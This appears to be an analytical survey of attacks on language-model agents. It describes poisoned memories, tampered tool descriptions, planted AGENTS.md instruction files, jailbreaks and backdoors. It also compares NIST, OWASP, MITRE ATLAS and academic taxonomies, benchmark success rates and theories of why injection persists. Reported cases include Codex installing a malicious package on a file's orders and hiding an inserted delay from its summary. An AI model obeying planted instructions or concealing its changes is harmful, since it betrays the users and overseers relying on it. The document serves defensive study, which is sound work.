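*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a defence against false memories that works at retrieval and doesn't depend on finding an instruction. It scores each memory as

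score = (weight × similarity to the question) + (bonus for a trusted source).

In one test, this defence did no better than no defence. In another, none of the memories needed to answer 120 questions survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. With a small bonus, a false memory that closely matches the question can still rank first, while a large bonus excludes all outside memories, even true and necessary ones. The paper proposes reserving a limited number of places for outside memories, but nobody has built that version yet.

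Source labels can also disappear. When an agent summarises an email and saves the summary, the saved text may look like the agent's own work. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a survey of memory security, which concludes that checks at retrieval or at the moment of action come too late by themselves. The system also has to record the source of any text it stores at the time of storage.

### Tool descriptions

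A model chooses a tool by reading its description, which an attacker can also change. Long and Li tampered with the descriptions in a function library shared by several language-model agents in an autonomous driving system. Their attacker had no access to the weights or the system prompts. The attack succeeded more than 86% of the time on two such systems, even with defences in the prompt.

Long and Li call this attack poisoning, but they also describe it as a deeper variant of prompt injection. For choosing a repair, it is better treated as injection, because restoring the descriptions should end the attack and retraining the model would not. The attack persists across sessions because the agent loads the same library each time. It is probably less robust to rewording, because the malicious descriptions imitate the format of a valid tool call, a format that Long and Li argue models favour.

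Malicious tools are also turning up outside the laboratory. Ox Security, a security vendor, surveyed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The survey covered ordinary code packages, MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol) and agent skills (packages of instructions for a particular job).

| Among flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
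|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Ox Security sells protection against such threats. Its percentages are shares of the components it flagged as suspicious, not of all 542,207, so without the number flagged, nobody can work out how common the problem is overall. The figures suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the harmful skills. Comparing versions may not help either, because Ox found that 82% of MCP servers, presumably of those it flagged, were malicious in the first version it saw, leaving no clean version for comparison.

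### Instruction files

Coding agents load instruction files such as AGENTS.md from a project's folder and treat them much like rules from the user. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the firm Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder containing instructions for Codex to install a malicious package.

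The file looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, and Codex followed it in more than 90% of the firm's tests. Codex refuses a short request to install a package, so again the wording matters as well as the meaning. Starting a new session doesn't end the attack, because the file stays in the folder. Deleting the file wouldn't be enough either, because Codex had also changed settings that apply to every project on the computer.

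Other software can also write such a file. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a compromised code library created an AGENTS.md file that made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library. That is reasonable in terms of access, because the attacker can already run code, but the repair differs because removing the library would leave the AGENTS.md file in place. NVIDIA recommends locking libraries to exact versions, watching instruction files for unexpected changes and testing the model against injections.

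### Choosing defences for a mixed attack

A defence can work as designed and still cover only part of an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary and asked whether it was helpful, and either answer made it save a malicious instruction to memory. Information-flow tracking can limit what an untrusted document makes the agent do when the agent reads it. But once the instruction is in memory, the agent may later treat it as trusted guidance, so the system also needs controls on what the agent may store and reuse.

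The same applies to the other mixtures. None of the attacks in this table changes the model's weights.

| Attack | Survives rewording? | Survives a fresh session with empty memory? | Defences to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | The request does, the suffix doesn't | No | Gibberish filter, refusal training |
| Learned trigger | The instruction does, the trigger doesn't | No | Gibberish filter, injection defences |
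| Image that causes a tool call | Often not, if someone re-encodes the image | No | Adversarial training on images, permission limits |
| Poisoned database | If the search still selects it | Yes | Control over who adds documents, a second source for important facts |
| Poisoned memory | Usually, once stored | No, unless the agent has copied it elsewhere | Injection defences, source records, review of new memories |
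| Tool description | Probably only in part | Yes | Fixed and reviewed versions, permission limits |
| Instruction file | In part | Yes | File monitoring, injection defences, permission limits |

If a vendor offers the company with the invoice assistant a product that stops "poisoning", the bookkeeper should ask whether it protects the training data, the document database, the agent's memory or the tool descriptions. A product that inspects only training data would do nothing about a false bank account number that the assistant saved to its memory from an email last month.

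## How do standards, surveys and benchmarks use the distinction?

Vendors that claim to protect against "poisoning" may mean different attacks, because standards bodies, industry groups and researchers classify attacks on AI systems by different criteria. For example, a false account number in the invoice assistant's memory counts as prompt injection in one published classification and as an insider attack in another.

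### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by whether the AI system is predictive (such as an image classifier) or generative (such as a language model). They then sort them by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal can be to violate integrity, availability or privacy. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants to get past the limits that the owner has put on the system.

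An index gives each class of attack a code and lists many of the classes under more than one goal. Indirect prompt injection has the code NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. An email that makes the invoice assistant pay a false bill therefore has the same code as one that makes it send out the supplier list.

For attacks on a running language model, the main division is whether the text comes from the user or a third party, and how the attacker found the text matters less. Optimised suffixes, hand-written role-play and prompts revised by an attacking model are all "direct prompting attacks" if the user sends them. The learned triggers of Neural Exec and the planted documents of PoisonedRAG both count as indirect injection. This division helps a company decide which inputs to distrust. It is less useful for choosing a filter, because a filter that catches gibberish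 suffixes will miss fluent instructions.

The altered invoice scan has no obvious place in the index. NIST calls attacks with adversarial examples *evasion*, which the index lists only for predictive systems. The invoice assistant is a generative system, although reading an amount off a scan is much like classification. Vassilev and colleagues note that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones, so a company could use the evasion entry, but it would miss that entry if it checked only the generative half of the index.

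A short section on agents describes them as vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative systems, with higher stakes because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. It also mentions that agents may have a memory, but the index has no entry for memory poisoning. Under NIST's definitions, an outsider whose email plants a false note in an agent's memory is carrying out an indirect prompt injection that takes effect later.

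### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth. In December 2025, OWASP added a list for agents, with entries for goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities, and memory and context poisoning. MITRE ATLAS is a database of attack techniques, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or stealing data.

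None of these publications discusses the invoice assistant, so the table applies their definitions to it. The ATLAS column uses entry names from late 2025.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP list for language models | OWASP list for agents | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a false approval | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | LLM prompt injection (indirect) |
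| Altered scan | Evasion, listed only for predictive systems | No close match | No close match | Craft adversarial data |
| Trigger planted in fine-tuning data | Backdoor poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poison training data |
| False note in memory | Indirect prompt injection | No entry of its own | Memory and context poisoning | AI agent context poisoning |
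| Jailbreak by a user | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection | No entry of its own | LLM jailbreak |

All four distinguish attacks on training (the planted trigger) from attacks on a running agent (the false approval), but they disagree about jailbreaks. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists the two as separate techniques, which is closer to Willison's distinction. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as a direct prompting attack meant to bypass output restrictions. A vendor that follows OWASP could therefore include requests for forbidden chemistry advice in its "prompt injection" results, which would then be weak evidence of whether an agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

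Attacks that share a label can also need different defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the example of PoisonedRAG, optimised suffixes and a jailbreak that spreads between agents, which all fall under OWASP's prompt injection entry. Chu makes the same point about two real incidents that fall under "insecure plugin design". In one, a malicious email connector secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the other, a project file made GitHub Copilot run code. Checking a connector before installing it would help with the first, and isolating what tools return would help with the second.

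This is a good argument against choosing defences from the label alone, but a weaker one against the lists themselves, which rank risks for developers and aren't meant to give one defence per entry. Chu's example also shows why the edition matters, because LLM07 was "Insecure plugin design" in OWASP's first list but is system prompt leakage in the 2025 list.

### How recent surveys divide the attacks

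Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their level of access. An external attacker can plant instructions or false data, or tamper with the descriptions and code of tools. A user-level attacker can write directly into the agent's input, and an internal attacker can poison the model or the memory.

Chu sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and by how long they take to have an effect. The seven layers of the system are the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, coordination with other agents, the surrounding ecosystem of packages and tool servers, and governance. The four time classes are numbered T1 to T4. In T1, the harm comes in the same model call as the attacker's text, and in T2 it comes later in the same session. In T3, the attack stays in stored memory and causes harm in a later session. T4 covers harm that doesn't depend on sessions, such as a dormant backdoor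 in the weights or a slow drift in behaviour.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and describes 32 families of threat. It labels each family with the component it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent researchers have tested it on. A family can have several labels of each kind. Direct and indirect injection belong to one family, and jailbreaks have their own.

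Another survey, *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), collected 284 attacks and sorted them by mechanism. It put each attack in exactly one of eight classes, according to the step that makes the attack work.

| Attack | Kim and colleagues: access | Chu: layer and time | Baek and colleagues: threat family | Truong-Le and colleagues: mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a false approval | External | Tools, T1 | Instruction hijacking | Prompt injection |
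| Altered scan | External, as false data | Model, T1 | Environmental manipulation | No close match |
| Planted trigger | Internal | Model, T4 | Trigger-activated behaviour or compromised component | Backdoor |
| False note in memory | Internal | Memory, T3 | Memory poisoning | Memory poisoning |
| Jailbreak by a user | User-level | Model, T1 | Safety bypass | No class of its own |

Kim and colleagues' treatment of the false note and the planted trigger seems inconsistent with their own rule, which sorts attacks by the access an attacker has when the attack runs, not while preparing it. On the day of the theft, the contractor who planted the trigger only has to email an invoice, as any outsider could. The memory attacks of Pulipaka and colleagues likewise needed only a document for the agent to read. Kim and colleagues judge internal attacks to be less practical, but they have in mind an attacker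 who edits the memory directly. Their judgement shouldn't reassure a company whose agent saves notes from its email.

Truong-Le and colleagues have a clearer rule for memory. An attack belongs to the memory class only if it can't work without the stored text. If the invoice assistant pays immediately because of a false approval, that is prompt injection, even if a copy of the email ends up in memory. Their backdoor class is broader than usual because it includes triggers hidden in tools, agent skills and chat templates as well as in weights. Knowing that an attack is a backdoor therefore doesn't tell a company how to repair the damage, since a template can be edited but a backdoored model usually has to be replaced.

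Adversarial examples fit these surveys least well. Truong-Le and colleagues left out those that don't lead to an action by an agent. The altered scan does make an agent pay the wrong amount, but none of the eight classes covers misreading an input. The scan could go in Chu's model layer, but that layer also includes jailbreaks, which need quite different defences.

### Counting the gaps in defence

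Chu's layers and time classes form a grid of 28 cells, seven of which have no defence. These are T2, T3 and T4 for the model, T3 and T4 for the ecosystem, and T4 for tools and for coordination between agents.

To fill the grid, Chu searched four databases for work published between January 2021 and April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers. Chu assigned the papers to cells without a second coder, and warns that any single cell could be off by one. Chu also grouped published defences into 15 classes and marked the cells that each class is claimed to cover.

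A cell can therefore look undefended when defences exist. Chu excluded language-model papers that don't involve agents, which rules out much of the work on finding backdoors in weights. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for dormant backdoors in a model, which belong in one of the seven empty cells. Chu's own recommendations for such backdoors include checking where a model came from and inspecting its weights.

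The count of seven empty cells may also be too low, because it relies on claims about what each defence covers. The only defence listed for multi-session attacks on tools is human review, which Chu says scales poorly. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, are counted as covering all four time classes, although Chu considers their practical coverage closer to T1 alone. If human review is excluded and interpretability tools are counted only for T1, ten cells are empty.

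The survey is also inconsistent about how many of the seven cells contain known attacks. Chu counts three, but the survey's table of papers has entries in six. The table also includes papers on defences and benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference. The grid is useful for spotting neglected areas, such as slow attacks through the ecosystem of packages and tools, but the exact number of gaps is not very reliable.

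Chu also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. If a defence reads only its own layer's data and the attacker puts the harmful material only in a different layer, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack.

The proof works only if the attack leaves no trace in the layer that the defence checks, and many attacks do leave one. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a backdoor in the model's weights, but it acted through a tool call, and a check on tool calls caught every upload. The result holds better for filters on incoming text than for limits on what an agent may do.

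Truong-Le and colleagues counted individual pairs of attack and defence instead of cells. They kept 98 of 186 candidate sources, with a cutoff of July 2026. These sources linked a particular defence to a particular attack in 660 cases.

| Evidence that the defence works against the attack | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Strong | 32 |
| Partial | 107 |
| Limited | 139 |
| Not tested | 382 |

Strong evidence supports fewer than 5% of the pairs. Of the 452 separate defences, 247 are meant to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two help an organisation recover afterwards. This imbalance matters most for poisoned memories and backdoors, which stay in place after the attacker has finished.

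Two people coded the sources independently before an adjudicator settled their differences. One listed 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 were on both lists. Both coders assigned a class to 159 of those, and they chose the same class 79% of the time. The classes are therefore fairly clear once coders agree on what the attack is, but the two often disagreed about what counts as one attack. The total of 284 and each class's share of it depend heavily on the adjudicator's decisions. Those shares also reflect what researchers write about, not how often each attack happens.

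### What a benchmark's number means

Baek and colleagues examined 11 security benchmarks and found that "attack success rate" means different things in different ones. It can be the share of attempts in which a model writes forbidden text, chooses a malicious tool, reveals information, finishes a harmful task or changes something in an outside system. They propose separating three levels:

- **Model compromise.** The attack changes what the model writes. The invoice assistant's model agrees that the false approval is valid.
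- **Agent compromise.** The attack changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. The assistant calls the payment tool.
- **System impact.** The attack causes a harmful change that someone can verify. The money leaves the account.

Suppose the false approval makes the assistant call the payment tool in 40 of 100 trials, but the company's software blocks every payment to an unknown account. A vendor could accurately advertise an attack success rate of 40%, measured at the second level, or 0%, measured at the third.

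AgentDojo, one of the most widely used benchmarks for injection, measures completed actions. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. The attacker is an outsider who can place text in what a tool returns, but can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the model's weights. After each run, a program written for that task checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. The benchmark also records whether the agent still completes ordinary tasks, so a defence can't score well by making the agent refuse everything.

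AgentDojo doesn't standardize the strength of the attack. Ying and colleagues found that the attack's phrasing made a large difference to the success rate on AgentDojo's cases, and Chen, Peng and colleagues found the same for repeated attempts. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack used and the number of attempts.

Attackers were in a similar position in the March 2026 public competition on indirect injection, but people wrote the attacks. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, an average of about 590 per participant and 20,900 per model, and all 13 models failed at least once.

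With so many attempts, even a strong model would probably have failed at least once. If each attempt had one chance in 7,000 of working, independently of the others, a model facing 20,900 attempts would be compromised at least once with 95% probability. The result therefore shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but not which of them were hard to attack.

The same agent can get very different results under each kind of test. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success.

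| Test | What it would probably report |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo's 629 cases, one attempt each | No successes at all (53% likely) or a handful |
| 15 attempts at a single task | 1.5% chance of at least one success |
| 20,900 attempts, as in the competition | About 21 successes, so "compromised" |

Real attempts are not independent, and people improve their attacks as they go, which a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture. The right test for the invoice assistant depends on who is likely to attack it. A criminal who sends the same false invoice to thousands of companies makes one attempt at each, while a dishonest supplier who can see which invoices get paid may try many times.

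Baek and colleagues also list an earlier, larger contest, with 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Its results included violations of a deployment's policies as well as prompt injection. Its success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from a contest about indirect injection alone, even though members of the public wrote the attacks in both.

Most benchmarks also cover only a single session. Chu found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks tested attacks that take effect in a later session or lie dormant in the weights. Baek and colleagues describe one that does test later-session attacks, AgentLAB, which plants a false memory in one phase and checks in a later one whether the agent acts on it. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they describe test agents working alone, so they provide little evidence of how an attack spreads between agents.

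No single benchmark in these surveys covers all three attacks on the invoice assistant. AgentDojo covers the false approval. The closest match for the altered scan in Chu's survey is the Agent Robustness Evaluation, which changes the pixels of web pages that an agent sees. Changes to fewer than 5% of the pixels succeeded 67% of the time against agents that browse by looking at the page. In some setups, letting the agent reflect or explore more options made the attack more successful. For the planted trigger, BackdoorLLM tests eight ways of building a backdoor into a language model, but it tests the model alone, not an agent with a payment tool.

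## Are these three problems or one?

Published classifications differ partly because researchers disagree about the underlying problem. Some treat all three attacks as one problem in machine learning. Others focus on prompt injection and see it as a failure of authority or judgement, or as the first step of a longer attack.

### One problem with one history

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. They base this on a recurring pattern in which one team publishes a defence against adversarial examples with good test results, and another soon breaks it with a variant of a known attack. They cite similar failures for defences against poisoning and backdoors, and in their own re-test, twelve language-model defences also failed.

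The best training method has also carried over, since SecPO used the approach that had worked for images, generating new attacks during training.

But the same paper says that simple algorithms that need little compute break image defences far better than any person could, whereas skilled people routinely outperform algorithms at attacking language models. A search program can adjust pixel values gradually and measure its progress. Text is harder to search this way because words are discrete and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known search for gibberish suffixes takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens.

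Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defences has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial examples. Their "exact same" claim is therefore most convincing as a claim about testing. Whatever the attack, a defence has to be tested against someone who knows how it works. This doesn't show that the attacks work in the same way. Spam filters also fail against people who adapt to them, but that doesn't make spam an adversarial example.

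### A problem of authority

The idea of a *confused deputy* comes from an incident on a shared computer. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, although the user did not, so it wrote the output there and the billing records were lost.

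The compiler had two sources of authority, its user's permissions and its own, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user without access to the billing file has no token for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

The invoice assistant is a deputy too, because it can pay from the company's account and an outsider can't. Hardy's user supplied only a file name, so the idea also covers a forged account number that comes with no instruction. A payment tool built on Hardy's principle would accept only a reference that the company's own software had issued for a supplier record, not an account number.

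In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C applied the idea to language models. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model because it has no separate categories for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

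This is also why David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection. Keeping commands and data separate fully protects a database, whereas marking data in a prompt or training a model to prioritise its instructions only makes an attack harder. Willison and NIST compared the causes of SQL injection and prompt injection, while David C objects mainly to the idea that they can be fixed in the same way. Developers who expect an equivalent fix may deploy agents where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

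David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent has. One suggested rule reduces an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, the invoice assistant couldn't pay an invoice after reading a stranger's email, so a separate program or the bookkeeper would have to pay it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that developers must use controls outside the model to enforce which instructions have authority.

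The confused deputy problem describes adversarial examples and data poisoning less well. In the altered scan example, the supplier was entitled to send an invoice and the assistant was entitled to pay it, but the model misread the amount, so the assistant paid 4,800 euros. When poisoning plants a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the deputy itself rather than tricking it into misusing its authority.

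### A problem of judging context

An email might ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use this example to argue that the important question is whether the approval is real, not whether the data contains instructions. An agent that ignores all claims of approval will also ignore true ones.

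*Contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, judges a flow of information by the norms of its context. Applying the theory to an agent's action means checking who requested it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what kind of action it is and under what authority the agent would act. An attacker can give the agent false information about any of these that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

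Their impossibility argument has four steps:

1. The agent decides on the basis of an observation O, which consists of facts it has verified and claims it hasn't.
2. Two situations can produce the same O. In one, the bookkeeper really did approve a 9,000-euro payment. In the other, an attacker forged the approval.
3. Since O is the same, the agent must pay with the same probability p in both.
4. It wrongly pays the forged invoice with probability p, and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p.

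The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An assistant that pays 20% of the time when it sees such an approval will pay 20% of the forged invoices and refuse 80% of the genuine ones.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that someone has already settled which action is right in each situation, that the attacker can produce the false claim, and that no available check tells the situations apart. If the assistant can phone the bookkeeper, for example, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they haven't proved that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment, but they predict that unresolvable cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

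The theorem also doesn't show how often an agent will be wrong. If 999 of 1,000 emailed approvals are genuine, an assistant that accepts them all makes one mistake. But attackers will send more forgeries once they learn that the assistant accepts them.

*ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a defence that checks whether an agent's actions follow from the evidence it has read, gives the example of an agent whose only evidence is a forged invoice. Paying the invoice is consistent with everything the agent can observe. The paper recommends signed records and checks on who issued the invoice.

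The experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that current agents judge context badly, but not that this is unavoidable. In the main test, an attacking model tried to make an email assistant send a message that the user hadn't authorised. The attacker had access to the assistant's system prompt and had three runs of up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. However, asking the user was the only check that would have settled whether the message was authorised, and the system prompt discouraged it by telling the assistant to send messages directly when this seemed appropriate.

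In another test, a colleague's email contained one authorised request and one that would have required writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. A clear rule from the user that external messages needed approval prevented most of these failures, cutting the rates to 0% and 12%.

Training against injections did not improve the agent's judgement. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of emails that falsely claimed authority. With the SecAlign version of the model, which is trained to resist injections, the rate was 88.2%. Without the false claim, the rates were almost as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so the models were mostly ignoring the limits of the user's request.

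### The comparison with social engineering

The impossibility proof would apply equally to a human clerk, and OpenAI makes a similar comparison. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into giving away money or information. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025, which looked like a routine message about company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. Detecting an email like this is as hard as detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the necessary context.

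OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking which controls would apply to a person in the agent's position. It also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person. But in December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

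The Decoder called the comparison misleading. One difference is that a lie usually has to be plausible to fool a person. Ye and colleagues tested an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. It worked 60% of the time with an absurd justification and 63% with a plausible one. Models can also obey text that contains no lie, as when Phi-3 confirmed attendance at a team-building event. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may fit newer models better.

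### Stages of one campaign

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, classify attacks by what they achieve at each step. The team, which includes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, uses *promptware* to mean malicious software in the form of prompts. It describes seven stages:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the context through prompt injection.
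2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected text makes the model look for useful files and tools.
4. **Persistence.** The text stays in the agent's memory or in a document that the agent will retrieve again.
5. **Command and control.** The agent regularly fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
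7. **Action on the objective.** The agent steals data, makes a payment or runs harmful code.

In this scheme, injection, jailbreaking and memory poisoning can all be part of one attack. An email that plants a false account number in the invoice assistant's memory gains access, persists and eventually causes a payment. The attack doesn't need a jailbreak, because paying invoices is the assistant's job. A company that can't stop the email can still block the stored note or the payment.

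Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but because the consequences differ. SQL injection mostly affects a database, while a hijacked agent can misuse any application it has access to.

The paper applies the stages to 36 incidents and studies. At least four stages appeared in none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack went through more than five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. The team chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers decided to build. The paper also counts stages generously. For example, it defines privilege escalation as jailbreaking, but in one attack on Microsoft's Copilot it counts the automatic use of a tool as privilege escalation.

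Brodt and colleagues offer the stages as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy", and accept that attackers may skip or combine them. This makes the scheme flexible but hard to prove wrong. The scheme also leaves out backdoors planted in training, because promptware acts only while the model is running.

### Could a model separate orders from data?

David C treats the lack of separation as inherent to language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model for this separation.

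Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof. It covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, without a mark of origin that attackers can't forge. If the model has to infer the source from its internal representation of the text, and both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

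½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 if they never overlap. With TV = 0.9, even a perfect classifier is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways, while training covers only finitely many. Training therefore can't guarantee that the model makes the same decision for all of them.

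The theorem shows only that security isn't guaranteed, which is weaker than showing that an attack exists, because a model might still handle every untested version correctly. The security property in the proof is also narrow. It only requires that re-encoding the same content doesn't change the model's decision, so an assistant that obeyed every false approval, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy it. The theorem is therefore more relevant to gibberish suffixes than to convincing lies.

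The proof doesn't apply to models with an unforgeable mark of origin, and Pant and colleagues name *ASIDE* as an early example. The software around the model labels each token as instruction or data. The model then splits the numbers that represent each data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). An outsider can't add or remove this mark by typing.

In the version built on Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of token apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Across six models, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text attacks and from 45% to 36% on another.

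These results are evidence that a language model can carry a reliable mark of where text came from. They also show that a model with this mark can still obey the wrong text. The tests used small models, single-turn tasks and no training against attacks. A more informative experiment would combine the mark with training like SecPO's and test the resulting model against adaptive attackers.

Even perfect separation wouldn't satisfy Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, because a mark shows where a sentence came from but not whether it is true. They therefore disagree with David C about what a solution would have to do, and a better architecture alone can't settle that.

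### Mechanism, entry point or remedy

The positions also differ in how they classify attacks. Classifying by mechanism makes the altered scan, the false approval and the planted trigger three problems, while classifying by entry point makes the scan and the false approval one problem because both arrive by email.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the problem by its remedy, which is to treat the model as untrusted and have software outside it block forbidden actions, whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a backdoor. Its researchers analysed 11 real attacks and found that each broke a basic rule about where information may flow. But outsiders carried out all 11 while the agent was running, so these attacks don't test whether the remedy works for backdoors. The remedy also doesn't block harmful actions that the rules allow, such as the payment on the altered scan.

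The mechanism matters more when a company has to choose training data or repair a compromised system, since a payment limit can reduce the damage from a backdoor but can't remove it. Even attacks that share a mechanism can be too varied to test as one class. Chang and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a family of attacks whose properties depend on the user's task and the surrounding system, so results from one setting may not apply in another.

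Several of these positions could be right at once. The following findings would help to decide between them:

| Position | Finding that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One machine-learning problem | One training method protects against altered images, injections and backdoors | Models that resist adaptive injections still obey planted triggers |
| Inherently confusable deputy | Adaptive attackers keep breaking models with built-in marks of origin | Such a model withstands years of adaptive attacks without outside limits |
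| Judging context | Agents that always know the source of text still accept false claims | Cheap checks settle nearly all doubtful cases without blocking genuine requests |
| Social engineering | Plausible lies work much better on new models than absurd ones | Absurd or honest text keeps working equally well |
| Stages of a campaign | Blocking a later stage prevents most real losses | Most real losses come from attacks with only one or two steps |
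| Systems problem | The same outside limits prevent most harm from all three attacks | Much of the harm comes from actions that the rules allow |
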